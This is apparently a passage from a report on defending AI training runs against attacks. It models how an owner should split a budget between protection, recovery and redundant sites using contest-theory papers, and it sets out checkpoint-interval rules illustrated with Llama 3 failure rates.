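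*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) contains a theorem with the opposite result. In its model, a defender divides a budget between detection and prevention, and should spend everything on prevention above a certain level of attacker capability. The difference comes from an assumption that detection also makes extreme losses worse. The stronger this side effect, the lower the level of attacker capability at which detection should get no funding. Recovery spending has no side effects in Paarporn and Xu's model, but some real recovery measures do. For example, extra copies of a checkpoint give a thief more places to steal it from.

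### A run that already has good checkpoints

Now let d = 1, so that existing recovery capacity is as large as the whole new budget, and keep e at 0.5. Recovery gets nothing until Y exceeds 2, and it doesn't take the whole budget until Y reaches 10. In general, recovery gets nothing as long as:

Y ≤ d + d²/e − X

The defender in this example would already recover in 1.5 times the fastest possible time. Spending the entire budget on recovery would cut that by a sixth, to 1.25 times. Against an attacker with Y = 1, spending it all on protection instead would lower the attack's chance of success from 100% to 50%.

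The owner of a large training run can already recover quickly from ordinary breakdowns, so the next dollar spent against attacks that leave the hardware working should go to protection, unless the attacker greatly outspends the owner.

Checkpoints cannot replace the chips lost when a site is destroyed, and a large d is reassuring only if e is small. Suppose rebuilding a site would take 180 days with existing arrangements and 10 days with unlimited preparation. The existing time is 18 times the minimum, so e = 17 at d = 1. The threshold then falls from Y = 2 to about Y = 0.06, and recovery should get 44% of the budget at Y = 1. The same owner could therefore be right to spend nothing more on recovering from intrusions and nearly half the budget on recovering from the destruction of a site.

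These results use a contest intensity of 1. The next table also gives the best recovery share for an intensity of 2. The defense budget is 1 and e is 0.5 throughout.

| Attack budget Y | No recovery capacity (d = 0), m = 1 | No recovery capacity (d = 0), m = 2 | Good recovery capacity (d = 1), m = 1 | Good recovery capacity (d = 1), m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 37% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
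| 0.5 | 50% | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 62% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 82% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With an intensity of 2 and no recovery capacity, the best share for recovery rises to 50% and then jumps to 100% at about Y = 0.87. At that point, an even split and an all-recovery budget have the same expected cost, and every split between them costs more, so there is no longer a single minimum. *The Self-Protection Problem* (2025), a survey of the underlying mathematics, warns that even with a simple all-or-nothing loss, the problem need not have a well-behaved optimum. The model therefore can't give a reliable percentage to an owner who has no recovery capacity and faces an attacker of similar strength. Its advice for a run that already recovers well is more reliable, since at both intensities the whole budget goes to protection up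 to Y = 2.

The floor on recovery time also affects the split. If money could shorten an outage without limit, the best recovery budget at d = 0 would be (X + Y)/2. Recovery would get at least half the budget, and all of it once Y reached 1 rather than 3. A higher floor shifts money toward protection. With e = 0.1, recovery gets 23% against a negligible attacker and takes the whole budget only at Y = 11. An owner who expects to wait months for back-ordered components, whatever else is ready, faces a high floor and should put more into protection. However, the model omits spending that lowers the floor itself, such as buying a spare component to keep in a warehouse. Dong and colleagues also find that the shape of the recovery curve matters. In their model, a nonlinear curve calls for less spending on defense, and less in total, than a linear one.

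### Runs with many parts

Paarporn and Xu illustrate the full model with three nodes of importance 1, 2 and 3, which have existing recovery capacities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.6. With X = 1, the best plan allocates about 25% of the budget to recovery even against a very weak attacker. They remark that one might have expected no spending on recovery, because keeping a weak attacker out is so much easier.

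Total recovery capacity is already 0.67, but nearly all of it is at the third node. Under the paper's formula, all new recovery money goes to the other two nodes until Y reaches about 1.6. A training run with excellent checkpoints and no replacement chips has the same imbalance. Its owner should look for the part that would take longest to restore, because the average across parts can hide it.

The model adds up the costs of the nodes, as if each did its own work, and assumes that they fall independently. Adding a common cause while keeping each node's chance of falling the same would leave the expected total cost unchanged. However, all the nodes would be more likely to fall together, which would make the bad case worse.

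Adding up the costs is a more serious problem for a synchronous run, where the loss of one part stops the rest. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) starts from a "weakest-link" game that fits better, because the defender succeeds only by committing more than the attacker at every node. The paper measures the attacker's relative strength as nY/X, which grows with the number of nodes, n.

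A similar effect appears with Paarporn and Xu's contest function. An attacker with a tenth of the defender's protection budget has a 9% chance of success against one guarded target. If the run needs ten parts and the defender guards each equally, the attacker can match the defender's spending on any one part and stop the run half the time. Having many separately guarded points of failure therefore makes the attacker stronger than the ratio of total budgets implies, which shifts money toward recovery. At Y = 0.2, with e = 0.5 and d = 0, the one-node formula assigns 42% of the budget to recovery. Treating the attacker as ten times stronger raises that share to 82%. A single perimeter around all ten parts avoids the problem because the defender doesn't have to divide the protection budget among them.

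Other risks to the run can also affect the split. In *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks*, Courbage, Loubergé and Peter (2017) study a decision-maker who can reduce the chance of only one loss. They find that adding a second risk, which the decision-maker can't influence, makes it worth spending more on preventing the first, even if the two losses rarely occur together. An owner who can't reduce the risk of public power grid failures may therefore have reason to spend more on preventing attacks.

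### Knowing what has fallen

Paarporn and Xu assume that the defender can't see which nodes have been successfully attacked, so it has to fund recovery at every node in advance, including those that turn out not to need it. This assumption is reasonable for hidden intrusions but poor for the destruction of a building, which the defender would see.

*Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* (Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn, 2025) relaxes this assumption. The defender spends part of the budget on protection before the attack. Each node has a sensor that may raise an alarm, and the defender then uses the alarms to decide where to spend the rest on recovery.

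A sensor can miss a fallen node or raise a false alarm. Suppose it raises an alarm at 90% of the nodes that have fallen and at 10% of those that haven't. If a node had a 10% chance of falling, an alarm raises the defender's estimate to 50%, because true alarms occur in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of cases and false ones in 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%. Without an alarm, the estimate falls to about 1%.

One paper concludes that better sensors shift money from recovery to protection. In its simulations with a budget of 10, total protection spending rose as the sensors caught more attacks and fell as false alarms became more common. Better sensors help the defender send recovery money to the right place, where it does more, so the defender needs less of it.

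They also argue that sensors help mainly by leading the defender to protect more, not by improving the response, but in a small example about 85% of the benefit comes from aiming recovery better. Take two equally important sites with e = 0.5 and d = 0, each facing attack effort equal to half the defender's whole budget. Without sensors, the best plan puts 27% into protection and has an expected cost of 3.73. Perfect sensors reduce the cost to 3.50 with the same split, because recovery money goes only to sites that have fallen. Raising protection to its new best level, 37%, reduces the cost only slightly more, to 3.46.

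The effect disappears with a single site because there is nowhere else to move money after an alarm. It also depends on recovery resources that can shift between sites, such as a pool of spare chips that can take over from either of two sites, rather than a repair crew and spare parts tied to one building.

Sensors are most useful where the defender isn't already expecting trouble, because a defender who is nearly sure that a node will fall has already prepared for it. In a two-node simulation with perfect sensors, the benefit peaked when one node had about a 10% chance of falling. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it is inconsistent about what happens when the chance is close to zero, so the simulation is better evidence. They also hold the attacker's effort fixed, whereas a real attacker who knew where the sensors were might go elsewhere.

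### Attackers who come back

All these contests happen once. If the same attacker returned three times with the same resources, and neither the protection nor the recovery capacity wore out, every plan would cost three times as much and the best split would stay the same. Repetition changes the best split when the defender can learn from one attack to the next or change the plan between attacks. *Self-protection and self-insurance for general risk models via a BSDE approach* (2025) models an owner who continuously adjusts both kinds of effort, but against random losses rather than an opponent.

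In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth and colleagues (2009) ask how well a defender can do by waiting for attacks and then moving protection to where they occur. This "reactive" security does not include restoring what an attack destroyed. They represent a system as a network of steps an attacker can take, such as getting from a web server to the database behind it. Protecting a step makes it more expensive for the attacker, and some steps are easier to protect than others.

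In each round, the defender divides a fixed budget among the steps an attacker might take. The attacker sees the division and picks a route, and the defender then learns which steps the attacker used. The defender starts with no knowledge and no protection in place. After each attack, a simple rule shifts the budget toward the steps used, with more going to those that are easier to defend.

They compare this rule with the best fixed defense that someone who knew the whole system could have chosen. With budget B, E possible steps and T attacks, the attacker's average profit per attack exceeds what it would have been against that ideal defense by at most:

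B × √(log E / 2T) + B × (log E + s) / T

where s measures how easy the steps are to defend on average. With 100 steps and s = 1, the gap after 100 attacks is at most 21% of the budget, and after 10,000 attacks it is under 2%. After a single attack, the bound is seven times the budget, which guarantees nothing.

Reacting to attacks can even work better than planning for them when the planner misjudges what the attacker wants. If only one of 20 similar-looking targets is valuable, a planner who can't identify it will protect all 20 equally. The attacker's return on each dollar is then 20 times what it would be against a defender who knew the target. A reactive defender learns which target matters by watching the attacks. Planners can also waste money on weaknesses that no attacker ever finds.

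The result holds only if the defender can move the budget freely and no single attack is catastrophic, because after a catastrophe the defender has no next round in which to use what it has learned. Routine attempts to break into a developer's network often meet both conditions. They are frequent, mostly survivable, and handled by staff who can turn to a different problem the next day. For these, Barth and colleagues recommend good monitoring and a quick response that takes account of all past attacks, with less weight on older ones, instead of reacting only to the latest.

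Physical defenses of a site meet neither condition. The owner can't move a hardened building after the first strike, and a strike that stops the run for six months may well be the only one. Fast recovery can change the second condition. If losing a site delays the run by three days instead of six months, the owner can still compete and can decide where to put guards with some knowledge of how the attacker operates. Fast recovery can't do this for stolen weights, because the first theft can't be undone and the owner has to pay for protection before seeing any attack.

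## Hardening existing sites or adding more of them

Paarporn and Xu's defender can guard a site or prepare to restore it, but can't build another. If a real owner built a second site able to carry the run, losing the first would no longer mean waiting for repairs. But the second site would use up money that could have gone to protection, and what is left would have to cover two sites instead of one.

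Whether that is a good trade depends on how the run uses its sites. Reliability engineers call a system parallel if it works as long as one part survives, and series if it needs every part. Two sites that can each carry the whole run form a parallel system. A synchronous run spread across two sites is a series system, because every step needs both. Hausken showed that the attacker's and defender's positions in one system are reversed in the other. In a series system, the attacker can choose which part to hit, so the defender has to protect them all. In a parallel system, it is the attacker who has to hit every part.

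### Sites and protection from one budget

Levitin and Hausken modeled parallel systems in 2008. The defender splits one budget between building identical, separate elements and protecting them. The attacker spreads its effort evenly over either all the elements or a chosen subset. The contest success function gives the probability that each attacked element is destroyed, and the damage is the demand that the surviving elements can't meet.

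Xiao and Peng (2018), in *Trade-Off Between Redundancy, Protection, and Imperfect False Targets in Defending Parallel Systems*, give formulas for a close relative of this model. Let X be the defender's budget, Y the attacker's, c the cost of an element, N the number of elements and Q the number attacked. If a unit of protection costs as much as a unit of attack, then:

protection per element: t = (X − cN) / N

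attack per attacked element: T = Y / Q

The defender moves first. The attacker sees the result and picks the Q that does the most harm, so the defender chooses the N that minimizes that harm. This order of moves suits data centers because they are hard to hide.

The attacker's choice of Q matters when the job needs several elements. Suppose a run needs three of five sites, each site has one unit of protection, and the attacker has five units of effort. The attacker must destroy at least three sites to stop the run. At m = 1, attacking all five succeeds half the time, and attacking only three succeeds 24% of the time. At m = 4, attacking all five still succeeds half the time, but attacking only three succeeds 69% of the time, so it is better to concentrate.

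In Xiao and Peng's numerical examples, the best number of elements rises with the defender's budget and falls as elements become more expensive or the attacker's budget grows. The defender can also buy decoys, which are a good investment while the attacker can't recognize them. As detection improves, the best plan shifts from decoys to real elements. Decoys are probably of little use for protecting AI training sites, since a building that draws hundreds of megawatts is difficult to fake.

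### How many sites

Suppose both budgets are 6, a site costs 1, m is 1, and any one site can carry the whole run. The attacker has to destroy every site, so it attacks them all. Both sides then divide their effort by N, which cancels out:

chance that one site falls: v = 6 / (6 + 6 − N)

chance of losing every site = v^N

With one site, 5 units are left for protection, and the site falls with probability 6/11, or 55%. With three sites, only 3 units are left and each site falls 67% of the time, but the chance that all three fall is 30%. With five sites, the chance that all of them fall rises to 46% because so little is left for protection.

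| Sites | Site cost 1, m = 1 | Site cost 2, m = 1 | Site cost 3, m = 1 | Site cost 1, m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 67% | 59% |
| 2 | 36% | 56% | 100% | 48% |
| 3 | 30% | 100% | – | 51% |
| 4 | 32% | – | – | 66% |
| 5 | 46% | – | – | 87% |

The best number of sites is three when each costs 1, two when each costs 2, and one when each costs 3. A higher contest intensity, m, also favors fewer sites, because thin protection then fails more often against a stronger attack. At m = 2 and a site cost of 1, the best number is two.

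When the attacker's budget is much larger than the defender's, the formula reduces to a rule of thumb of spending 1/(m + 1) of the defender's budget on sites and the rest on protecting them. That share is half at m = 1 and a third at m = 2, which gives the three sites and two sites in the table, respectively. The best number of sites is higher against a weak attacker, for example four at m = 1 when the attack budget is 1 instead of 6. With the attack budget back at 6, doubling the defender's budget to 12 raises the best number to seven and cuts the chance of total loss to 1.4%.

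The cost of a site matters more than any of these other factors. In the example at m = 1, a second site is worth buying only if it costs less than about 36% of the defense budget. Harris and Harris describe a data center worth $2 billion. An owner with $100 million to spend on defense can't afford to build a second one for safety alone, and should harden the first.

The example is more realistic for an owner who already has several campuses. The cost of adding a site is then the cost of preparing an existing campus to take over the run, with things such as compatible software, a local copy of the checkpoint and an agreement about whose work stops. The same arithmetic applies to cheap elements such as checkpoint stores, where the budget allows many copies and the risk of theft limits their number.

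### Accidents as well as attacks

Sites also face accidental fires, floods and power failures. *Redundancy vs. Protection in Defending Parallel Systems Against Unintentional and Intentional Impacts* extends Levitin and Hausken's model to cover both accidents and attacks on a system that needs only one surviving element. An accident has its own strength, which a second contest success function compares with the defender's protection.

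General protection works against both accidents and attacks, while special protection works against only one of them. A sturdier building might be general protection. Guards and flood barriers are special protection, because guards do nothing about a flood and a flood barrier does little about an intruder. A spare site helps in either case, so a model that covers only attacks leaves out part of the argument for redundancy.

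The order of events also matters, because an attacker who strikes after an accident knows which elements it destroyed and concentrates on the survivors. In the three-site example, suppose an accident has already disabled one site. The attacker now puts 3 units of effort into each remaining site instead of 2, and the chance of losing both is 56%. If the attacker didn't know about the accident and still spread its effort over all three sites, the chance would be 44%, so the owner has a reason to keep the accident secret.

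Suppose each site also has a 10% chance of an accident that its protection can't prevent. If the accidents come before the attack, the chance of losing all three sites rises from 30% to 38%. If they come after it, the chance is 34%, because accidents are no more likely to hit the sites that survived the attack. Three sites are still the best number when accidents come first, since the chance of losing every site is 40% with four sites and 44% with two.

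Eryilmaz (2026) compares protection with redundancy by average time to failure and by cost, for random failures with no attacker. The protection can break down, after which the part it protected fails at its normal, higher rate. In a simple case, two identical parts running side by side without repair last 1.5 times as long, on average, as one part. Protection that never broke down would have to cut a single part's failure rate by a third to do as well.

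### Splitting one site in two

An owner who can't afford a second full-size site might split the planned capacity between two smaller ones. This looks like a cheap way to avoid having everything in one place, because the total number of chips stays the same.

The single site in the example has 5 units of protection against 6 units of attack. If it is split into two halves at no extra cost, each half has 2.5 units of protection against 3 units of attack, so each falls with probability 6/11, the same as for the whole site.

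If the run needs both halves, it stops when either one falls, and the chance of that rises from 55% to 1 − (5/11)² = 79%. If the run can continue on one half, it stops completely only when both fall, and the chance drops to (6/11)² = 30%. The expected share of capacity lost is 55% in every case.

Suppose it takes 40 days to replace what an attack destroys, and that a run with half its chips makes half the progress. The undivided site has a 55% chance of a 40-day delay. If the site is split into two halves and the run can continue on one, it has a 30% chance of losing 40 days, a 50% chance of losing 20 and a 21% chance of losing none. The average delay is about 22 days either way, so an owner who mainly fears the 40-day case should prefer the split, while one who cares only about the average should be indifferent. If the run stops whenever either half is missing, the average rises to 32 days.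 Splitting the site therefore helps only if the run can tolerate the loss of one half, which some newer training methods allow but ordinary synchronous training doesn't.

Hausken and Levitin (2008), in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*, prove that if every lost unit of capacity does the same damage, splitting a system into any number of equal parts does not change the expected damage when the split is free, and increases it when the split takes money away from protection.

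Their proof assumes the contest intensity stays the same, which they doubt. Greater distance between the parts makes it harder for the attacker to concentrate an attack and for the defender to deliver protection, so luck matters more and the intensity falls. Dispersed parts might also be more visible or easier to reach, which could raise the intensity. A lower intensity helps whichever side has fewer resources, so a fall would be a reason to split only for a defender with fewer resources than the attacker.

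If splitting changes the intensity from m to μ, solving their inequality gives the most that the defender should pay for it:

s < X − Y × (X / Y)^(m/μ)

For the site with 5 units of protection against 6 of attack, a fall in intensity from m = 2 to μ = 1 would justify spending up to 0.83 units on dispersal, a sixth of the protection budget. But nobody has measured the intensity for one large data center, let alone how it would change for two small ones, so a possible fall in intensity is a weak reason to disperse.

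When the formula gives a negative limit, the defender would split the system only if someone else paid. Hausken and Levitin suggest a government might pay when a private company runs nationally important infrastructure. A government that cared more than the developer did about a complete stop could have the same reason to subsidize a second site.

### Partial spares and shared links

Some runs need more than one site but not all of them. Hausken and Levitin also treat these cases, using two measures of damage. Under the first, the system fails completely if it falls short of demand, while under the second, the damage is proportional to the shortfall. The first measure fits a synchronous run that can't be rearranged, and the second fits a run that only slows down.

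Under the first measure, a partial spare can be worse than no spare. Suppose the run needs two half-size sites, each costing 0.5, and the owner builds three. With both budgets still at 6 and m at 1, each site falls with probability 57%, and the chance that at least two fall, leaving too few for the run, is 61%. A single full-size site falls with probability 55%. With four half-size sites, the chance that fewer than two survive is 48%. Two full-size sites provide the same capacity for the same money, and the chance that both fall is only 36%.

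Small sites do badly here because each one is more likely than not to fall, and with more sites, the share lost is more reliably close to the average. When attacks usually fail, the same effect helps the defender. Four half-size sites are better than two full-size ones if each site has less than a one-in-three chance of falling, and worse otherwise. An owner facing a strong attacker is therefore better off with a few complete sites than with many small ones.

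Another way to fund protection is to build fewer modules than the job needs. *Meeting a demand vs. enhancing protections in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) separates planned losses, which come from having too few elements to meet demand, from forced losses, which come from an attack. Suppose a run could use four modules costing 1 each. Under the usual attack, four modules sharing 2 units of protection leave one working on average. Three modules sharing 3 units also leave one, so the smaller cluster does no better under attack and has a quarter less capacity the rest of the time. At m = 2, an average of 0.6 modules survive in the smaller cluster, compared with 0.4 in the larger one. But if the chance of an attack is 10%, that advantage is worth only 0.02 modules on average, and there is a 90% chance that the run is one module short without any benefit.

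Sites also differ in capacity and in how much they cost to defend. In *Protection vs. separation in parallel non-homogeneous systems*, Hausken and Levitin (2009) consider parts of unequal capacity. When neither side has a fixed budget and the unit costs of attack and defense are the same for every part, splitting the system isn't worthwhile. It can become worthwhile if enough of the parts, especially the large ones, become cheaper to defend. The location of a second site may therefore matter as much as having one. For example, a remote campus with one access road might be cheap enough to defend to justify a split that wouldn't be justified between two city buildings.

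Sites that back each other up also need a connection. In *Defense and Attack of Performance-Sharing Common Bus Systems*, Zhai, Ye and colleagues (2017) study components that each serve a local demand and send spare capacity to the others over a shared link, as power stations do through the grid. The link gives the system redundancy. If it fails, every component has to meet its own demand, and the system becomes a series system.

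Suppose two linked sites each run their own job, either is large enough to carry both jobs, and each has a 60% chance of surviving an attack. The chance that both jobs continue is 84% if the link works and 36% if it doesn't. If the link itself has a 50% chance of surviving, the overall chance is 60%, which is no better than having both jobs at one site with the same chance of survival. The defender in Zhai and colleagues' model therefore has to divide its budget between the sites and the link. The attacker faces the same choice and can hit the sites without breaking the link first.

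An owner can also add redundancy inside a site. An owner who buys two power supplies and two cooling plants could build two separate lines, each with its own power and cooling, or connect everything so that either power supply works with either cooling plant. If each of the four parts has a 50% chance of being knocked out, the site keeps working 44% of the time with separate lines and 56% of the time with the connected design. Hausken models a contest in which attacker and defender both choose their effort, and also finds that the defender prefers the connected design to separate lines, other things equal.

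Both designs assume that the parts fail independently. Hausken advises treating parts that depend heavily on one another as a single part. If one attack could disable a whole campus, the campus counts as one part no matter how many generators it has.

### The dispute over Hausken's equilibria

The economists Dan Kovenock and Brian Roberson criticized Hausken's results on series and parallel systems and his work with Levitin. They questioned whether the strategies in these models are the best that each side can do.

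In Hausken's model, both sides choose their effort at the same time. Each side's payoff is the value it places on the outcome, times its chance of getting it, minus the cost of its effort. Hausken looked for the point where neither side could gain from a small change in effort. In a comment on the published article, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) pointed out that a side might still gain from a large change. Either side can guarantee itself a payoff of zero by making no effort, so a solution that gives one side a negative payoff can't be an equilibrium.

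This rules out many cases. For a series system with n parts, m = 1 and equal costs, Hausken's solution is an equilibrium only if:

value of the system to the defender ≥ (n − 1) × value to the attacker of disabling it

The defender has to value a two-part system at least as much as the attacker values disabling it, and a ten-part system at least nine times as much. A rival developer might care about stopping a run nearly as much as the owner cares about finishing it, so a run with three or more separately guarded, indispensable parts could easily fall outside the valid range.

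Hausken had assumed that a side with a negative payoff would give up, leaving the other to win with an arbitrarily small effort. Kovenock and Roberson showed that this outcome isn't stable either, because the side that gave up could return and win with very little effort of its own.

In a reply first posted in 2010, Hausken denied any technical error, arguing that the original article already required both payoffs to be non-negative and that its treatment of the other cases was one possible assumption among many. Hausken agreed that those cases have no equilibrium in which each side follows a single fixed plan, but questioned whether they were realistic and asked for evidence. Kovenock and Roberson answered that most of the reply was tangential or irrelevant. In a final response, Hausken accepted that "corner solution" should have been "corner assumption", and that non-negative payoffs are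 necessary for an equilibrium but had not been shown to be sufficient.

Kovenock and Roberson were right about the equilibria, and Hausken conceded the main point. Their criticism of Hausken's work with Levitin is less conclusive. They listed the 2008 protection-and-redundancy model among papers that wrongly treat an even spread of effort as optimal. Hausken replied that many of the listed papers don't look for a simultaneous equilibrium, because the defender moves first and the attacker responds to what it sees.

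That is a fair defense, but the even spread needs separate justification. In the site-number example, if the owner protects some sites more heavily than others, an attacker that sees this can divide its effort in the same proportions. Every site then falls with the same probability as under even protection, so uneven protection can't reduce the chance of total loss. When protection is even, the attacker also does best to spread its effort evenly, because each extra unit at one site adds less than the unit before it. This argument works at any contest intensity, so all the figures in the site table hold when the attacker can see the defenses.

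At m = 1 they also hold when it can't. Each side in the example has a fixed budget with no other use, so neither gains by withdrawing, and the problem Kovenock and Roberson found doesn't arise. At m = 2, secrecy changes the best plan. An owner of two sites could secretly give all 4 units of protection to one chosen at random. The chance of losing both would fall from 48% to 36%, because the attacker would waste effort on the unprotected site. With three sites it would fall to 33%, so three would again be better than two. Levitin and Hausken (2010), in *Separation in homogeneous systems with independent identical elements*, model a defender who protects only some elements without the attacker knowing which. Secrecy is plausible for monitoring and access controls, but much less so for a reinforced building.

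Spreading defenses evenly is harder to justify for a series system. Kovenock and Roberson report that in the winner-take-all limit, where the stronger side always wins, an attacker who needs to destroy only one part never attacks more than one, and chooses it unpredictably. In their four-target experiment with Roman Sheremeta, over 80% of attackers behaved this way. Even at m = 1, where theory predicts an attack on every target, almost 45% attacked just one. *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* extends the winner-take-all case to an attacker who tries to disconnect a network, and again finds equilibria in which both sides randomize.

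If the site is split and the run needs both halves, concentrating the attack on one half makes little difference. At m = 1, attacking one half stops the run 71% of the time, and attacking both stops it 79% of the time. At m = 2, the figures are 85% for one half and 83% for both. In every case, the owner is worse off than with a single site.

The corrected theory still favors redundancy, but less strongly than Hausken's assumption did. Kovenock and Roberson give the equilibrium that Derek Clark and Kai Konrad worked out for m = 1 when the condition on values fails. With three parts and two sides that value the outcome equally, if the run needs all three parts, the owner protects them only half the time, gains nothing on average, and loses the run 85% of the time. If any one part is enough, the attacker attacks only half the time and gains nothing on average, and the owner loses the run 15%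 of the time. If the side with the negative payoff gave up, as Hausken assumed, the owner would always lose the run in the first case and never in the second. These figures leave out the cost of building the parts, which is usually the largest cost for full-size training sites.

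## Checkpoints and how much work an attack can destroy

A site that survives an attack can take over the run only if it has a usable checkpoint. The amount of work it must repeat depends on how often the run saved checkpoints, and a rule from the 1970s gives the best interval between them.

### What a checkpoint holds

Besides the weights, a checkpoint holds mostly optimizer state, which includes two running averages for each weight. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the total at 14 bytes per weight. Two bytes hold the weight in the rounded form used for most of the arithmetic, four hold a more precise copy, and the running averages take four each. A checkpoint for a model with 400 billion weights therefore takes 5.6 terabytes, close to the estimate of a little over 5 terabytes from Maurya and colleagues' measurements. For a model with 2 trillion weights, the size of one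 that Salpekar and colleagues mention, it takes 28 terabytes.

Each chip saves only its own part of the model, so a checkpoint consists of many files. The checkpoint is useless if a part is missing or if the parts come from different training steps. Han and colleagues' system, TierCheck, marks a checkpoint as complete only after confirming that every part has arrived, and ignores unmarked checkpoints during recovery.

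Before a restarted run can continue, its chips have to reconnect, which takes longer in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. The first training step after a restart can also take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step.

### How often to save

J. W. Young published the standard rule in 1974, and J. T. Daly refined it in 2006. Let C be the time the run pauses for each save, t the interval between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a share C/t of the running time. A failure comes halfway through an interval on average, so it destroys t/2 of work, and this happens once every M. Together:

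overhead = C/t + t/(2M)

The overhead is lowest where its slope is zero:

−C/t² + 1/(2M) = 0, so t = √(2CM)

At that interval the two overheads are equal, as *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) points out, and they total √(2C/M).

C covers only the time the run is paused for a checkpoint. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) report in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* that writing a whole checkpoint takes several minutes on a large system, but most of that happens in the background, so the run typically stops for only seconds.

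Restarting adds to the time lost in each failure, and refined versions of the rule account for it in different ways. Saxena and colleagues' formula adds the restart time to M, while *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) subtracts it. With failures three hours apart and a ten-minute restart, either adjustment changes the best interval by only about 3%. The interval doesn't need to be precise, because even one twice as long as the best raises the overhead by only a quarter.

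For a real value of M, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of training. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update software, and 419 were unexpected. Operators can save just before a planned stop, so only the unexpected ones need to count. They came 3.1 hours apart on average, which makes M 186 minutes. (Dividing by all 466 gives the figure of 2.78 hours.) If each save paused the run for 30 seconds:

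t = √(2 × 0.5 × 186) = 13.6 minutes

overhead = √(2 × 0.5 / 186) = 7.3%

A typical failure would then destroy 6.8 minutes of work. With a five-second pause, the best checkpoint interval falls to 5.6 minutes and the overhead to 3%.

Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures from a job on about 32,000 chips, which had 678 unexpected interruptions, or 2.3 per thousand servers per day. With eight chips to a server, that is one every 2.6 hours. The job had twice as many chips as Llama 3 but failed only slightly more often, so its failure rate per chip was about 40% lower. At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would fail every 50 minutes. Meta's figure for that size is 18 minutes, so scaling by chip count gives only a rough estimate. Scaling also works poorly for small jobs. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure of 7.9 hours between failures on 1,024 chips, where scaling down from Llama 3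 would predict about two days.

Actual intervals have often been longer than the rule recommends. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes as typical for large runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek saved every five minutes, according to *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), because its storage system could write a checkpoint in seconds. A 30-minute interval would be far too long for a synchronous run that failed every 18 minutes on average and had to return to its last checkpoint each time, because the run would reach the next save in only 19% of attempts.

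### An attacker who chooses the moment

Young's rule assumes that failures come at random. An attacker who knew the schedule could strike just before each save and destroy a whole interval of work instead of half:

overhead = C/t + t/M

The best interval is now √(CM), and the overhead is 2√(C/M), which is √2 (about 1.4) times as high as before. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the same interval, to a first approximation, for errors that force a system to repeat the whole segment since its last checkpoint.

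| Time between interruptions | Pause per save | Random failures: interval, overhead | Worst-timed attacks: interval, overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 186 minutes | 5 seconds | 5.6 minutes, 3.0% | 3.9 minutes, 4.2% |
| 186 minutes | 30 seconds | 13.6 minutes, 7.3% | 9.6 minutes, 10.4% |
| 18 minutes | 5 seconds | 1.7 minutes, 9.6% | 1.2 minutes, 13.6% |
| 18 minutes | 30 seconds | 4.2 minutes, 24% | 3.0 minutes, 33% |

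The last column assumes that every interruption is a perfectly timed attack. If only one in ten is, the best interval is 5% shorter than the ordinary one. Even if all of them are, keeping the ordinary schedule makes the overhead only 6% higher than the best schedule would. Owners therefore have little reason to change the schedule because of attackers. Attackers who can't find out when the saves happen can only time their attacks at random.

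Perfect timing raises the expected rollback loss from a single attack in the Llama 3 example from 6.8 minutes to 13.6. If the attack also put the hardware out of use for 40 days, those extra minutes would add about 0.01% to the delay. The rollback loss stays at minutes or hours as long as a recent checkpoint survives, while replacing the hardware can take weeks or months. Saving checkpoints more often therefore does little to shorten the delay from losing a site.

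Damage that takes time to notice, such as tampering, is an exception because the newest checkpoints may contain it. Saxena and colleagues conclude that when detection takes longer than the usual interval, the best interval becomes slightly longer than the detection time. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* finds instead that Young's formula holds however long detection takes. The accounting for tampering supports the second finding, because the interval doesn't affect how much work is done between the fault and its discovery. Saxena and colleagues round the detection time down to a whole number of intervals, which makes a delay slightly shorter than one interval appear to add no lost work. They also point out that a fault can be detected during a save and spoil the newest checkpoint, which is another reason to keep more than one.

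### Faster saves and faster restarts

For ordinary breakdowns, an owner can still gain a lot by shortening the pause and the restart. Saving to disk at every step is usually too slow. *Zero-I/O Fault Recovery for Sharded Deep Learning via Dynamic Framework Dependency Rebinding* (Chen and Zhu, 2026) reports a test with a 1.2-billion-weight model on four chips, where even the fastest background method lengthened each step from 1.0 to 7.7 seconds. The slowdown is proportionally smaller when steps are long, and the paper estimates 12% for a 7-billion-weight model with 220-second steps.

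Several recent systems keep copies in memory instead. In Zhao and colleagues' FFTrainer, each machine sends part of its state to a neighbor's memory at every step, while the network is idle. It sends only what no other machine holds. That can include parts of the optimizer state but not the weights, which several groups of chips already have. Leaving out the duplicates shrinks the copy by at least 90%. Recovery took 29 seconds, compared with 994 for an earlier in-memory system that spent 813 seconds setting up replacement machines and installing software on them. FFTrainer cut that setup to 7 seconds by preparing the machines in advance, so most of the improvement came from a measure that owners could adopt without changing how they save checkpoints.

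TierCheck keeps compressed records of each step's changes in a machine's own memory and in a neighboring machine's, and sends a full copy to remote storage every 50 steps. After a failure, it restores from the nearest copy that survived. In a deliberately demanding test, saving at every step slowed training by 11–15%, a slowdown that would add at least ten days to a hundred-day run. When TierCheck saved every fifth step instead, the slowdown was at most 3.5%.

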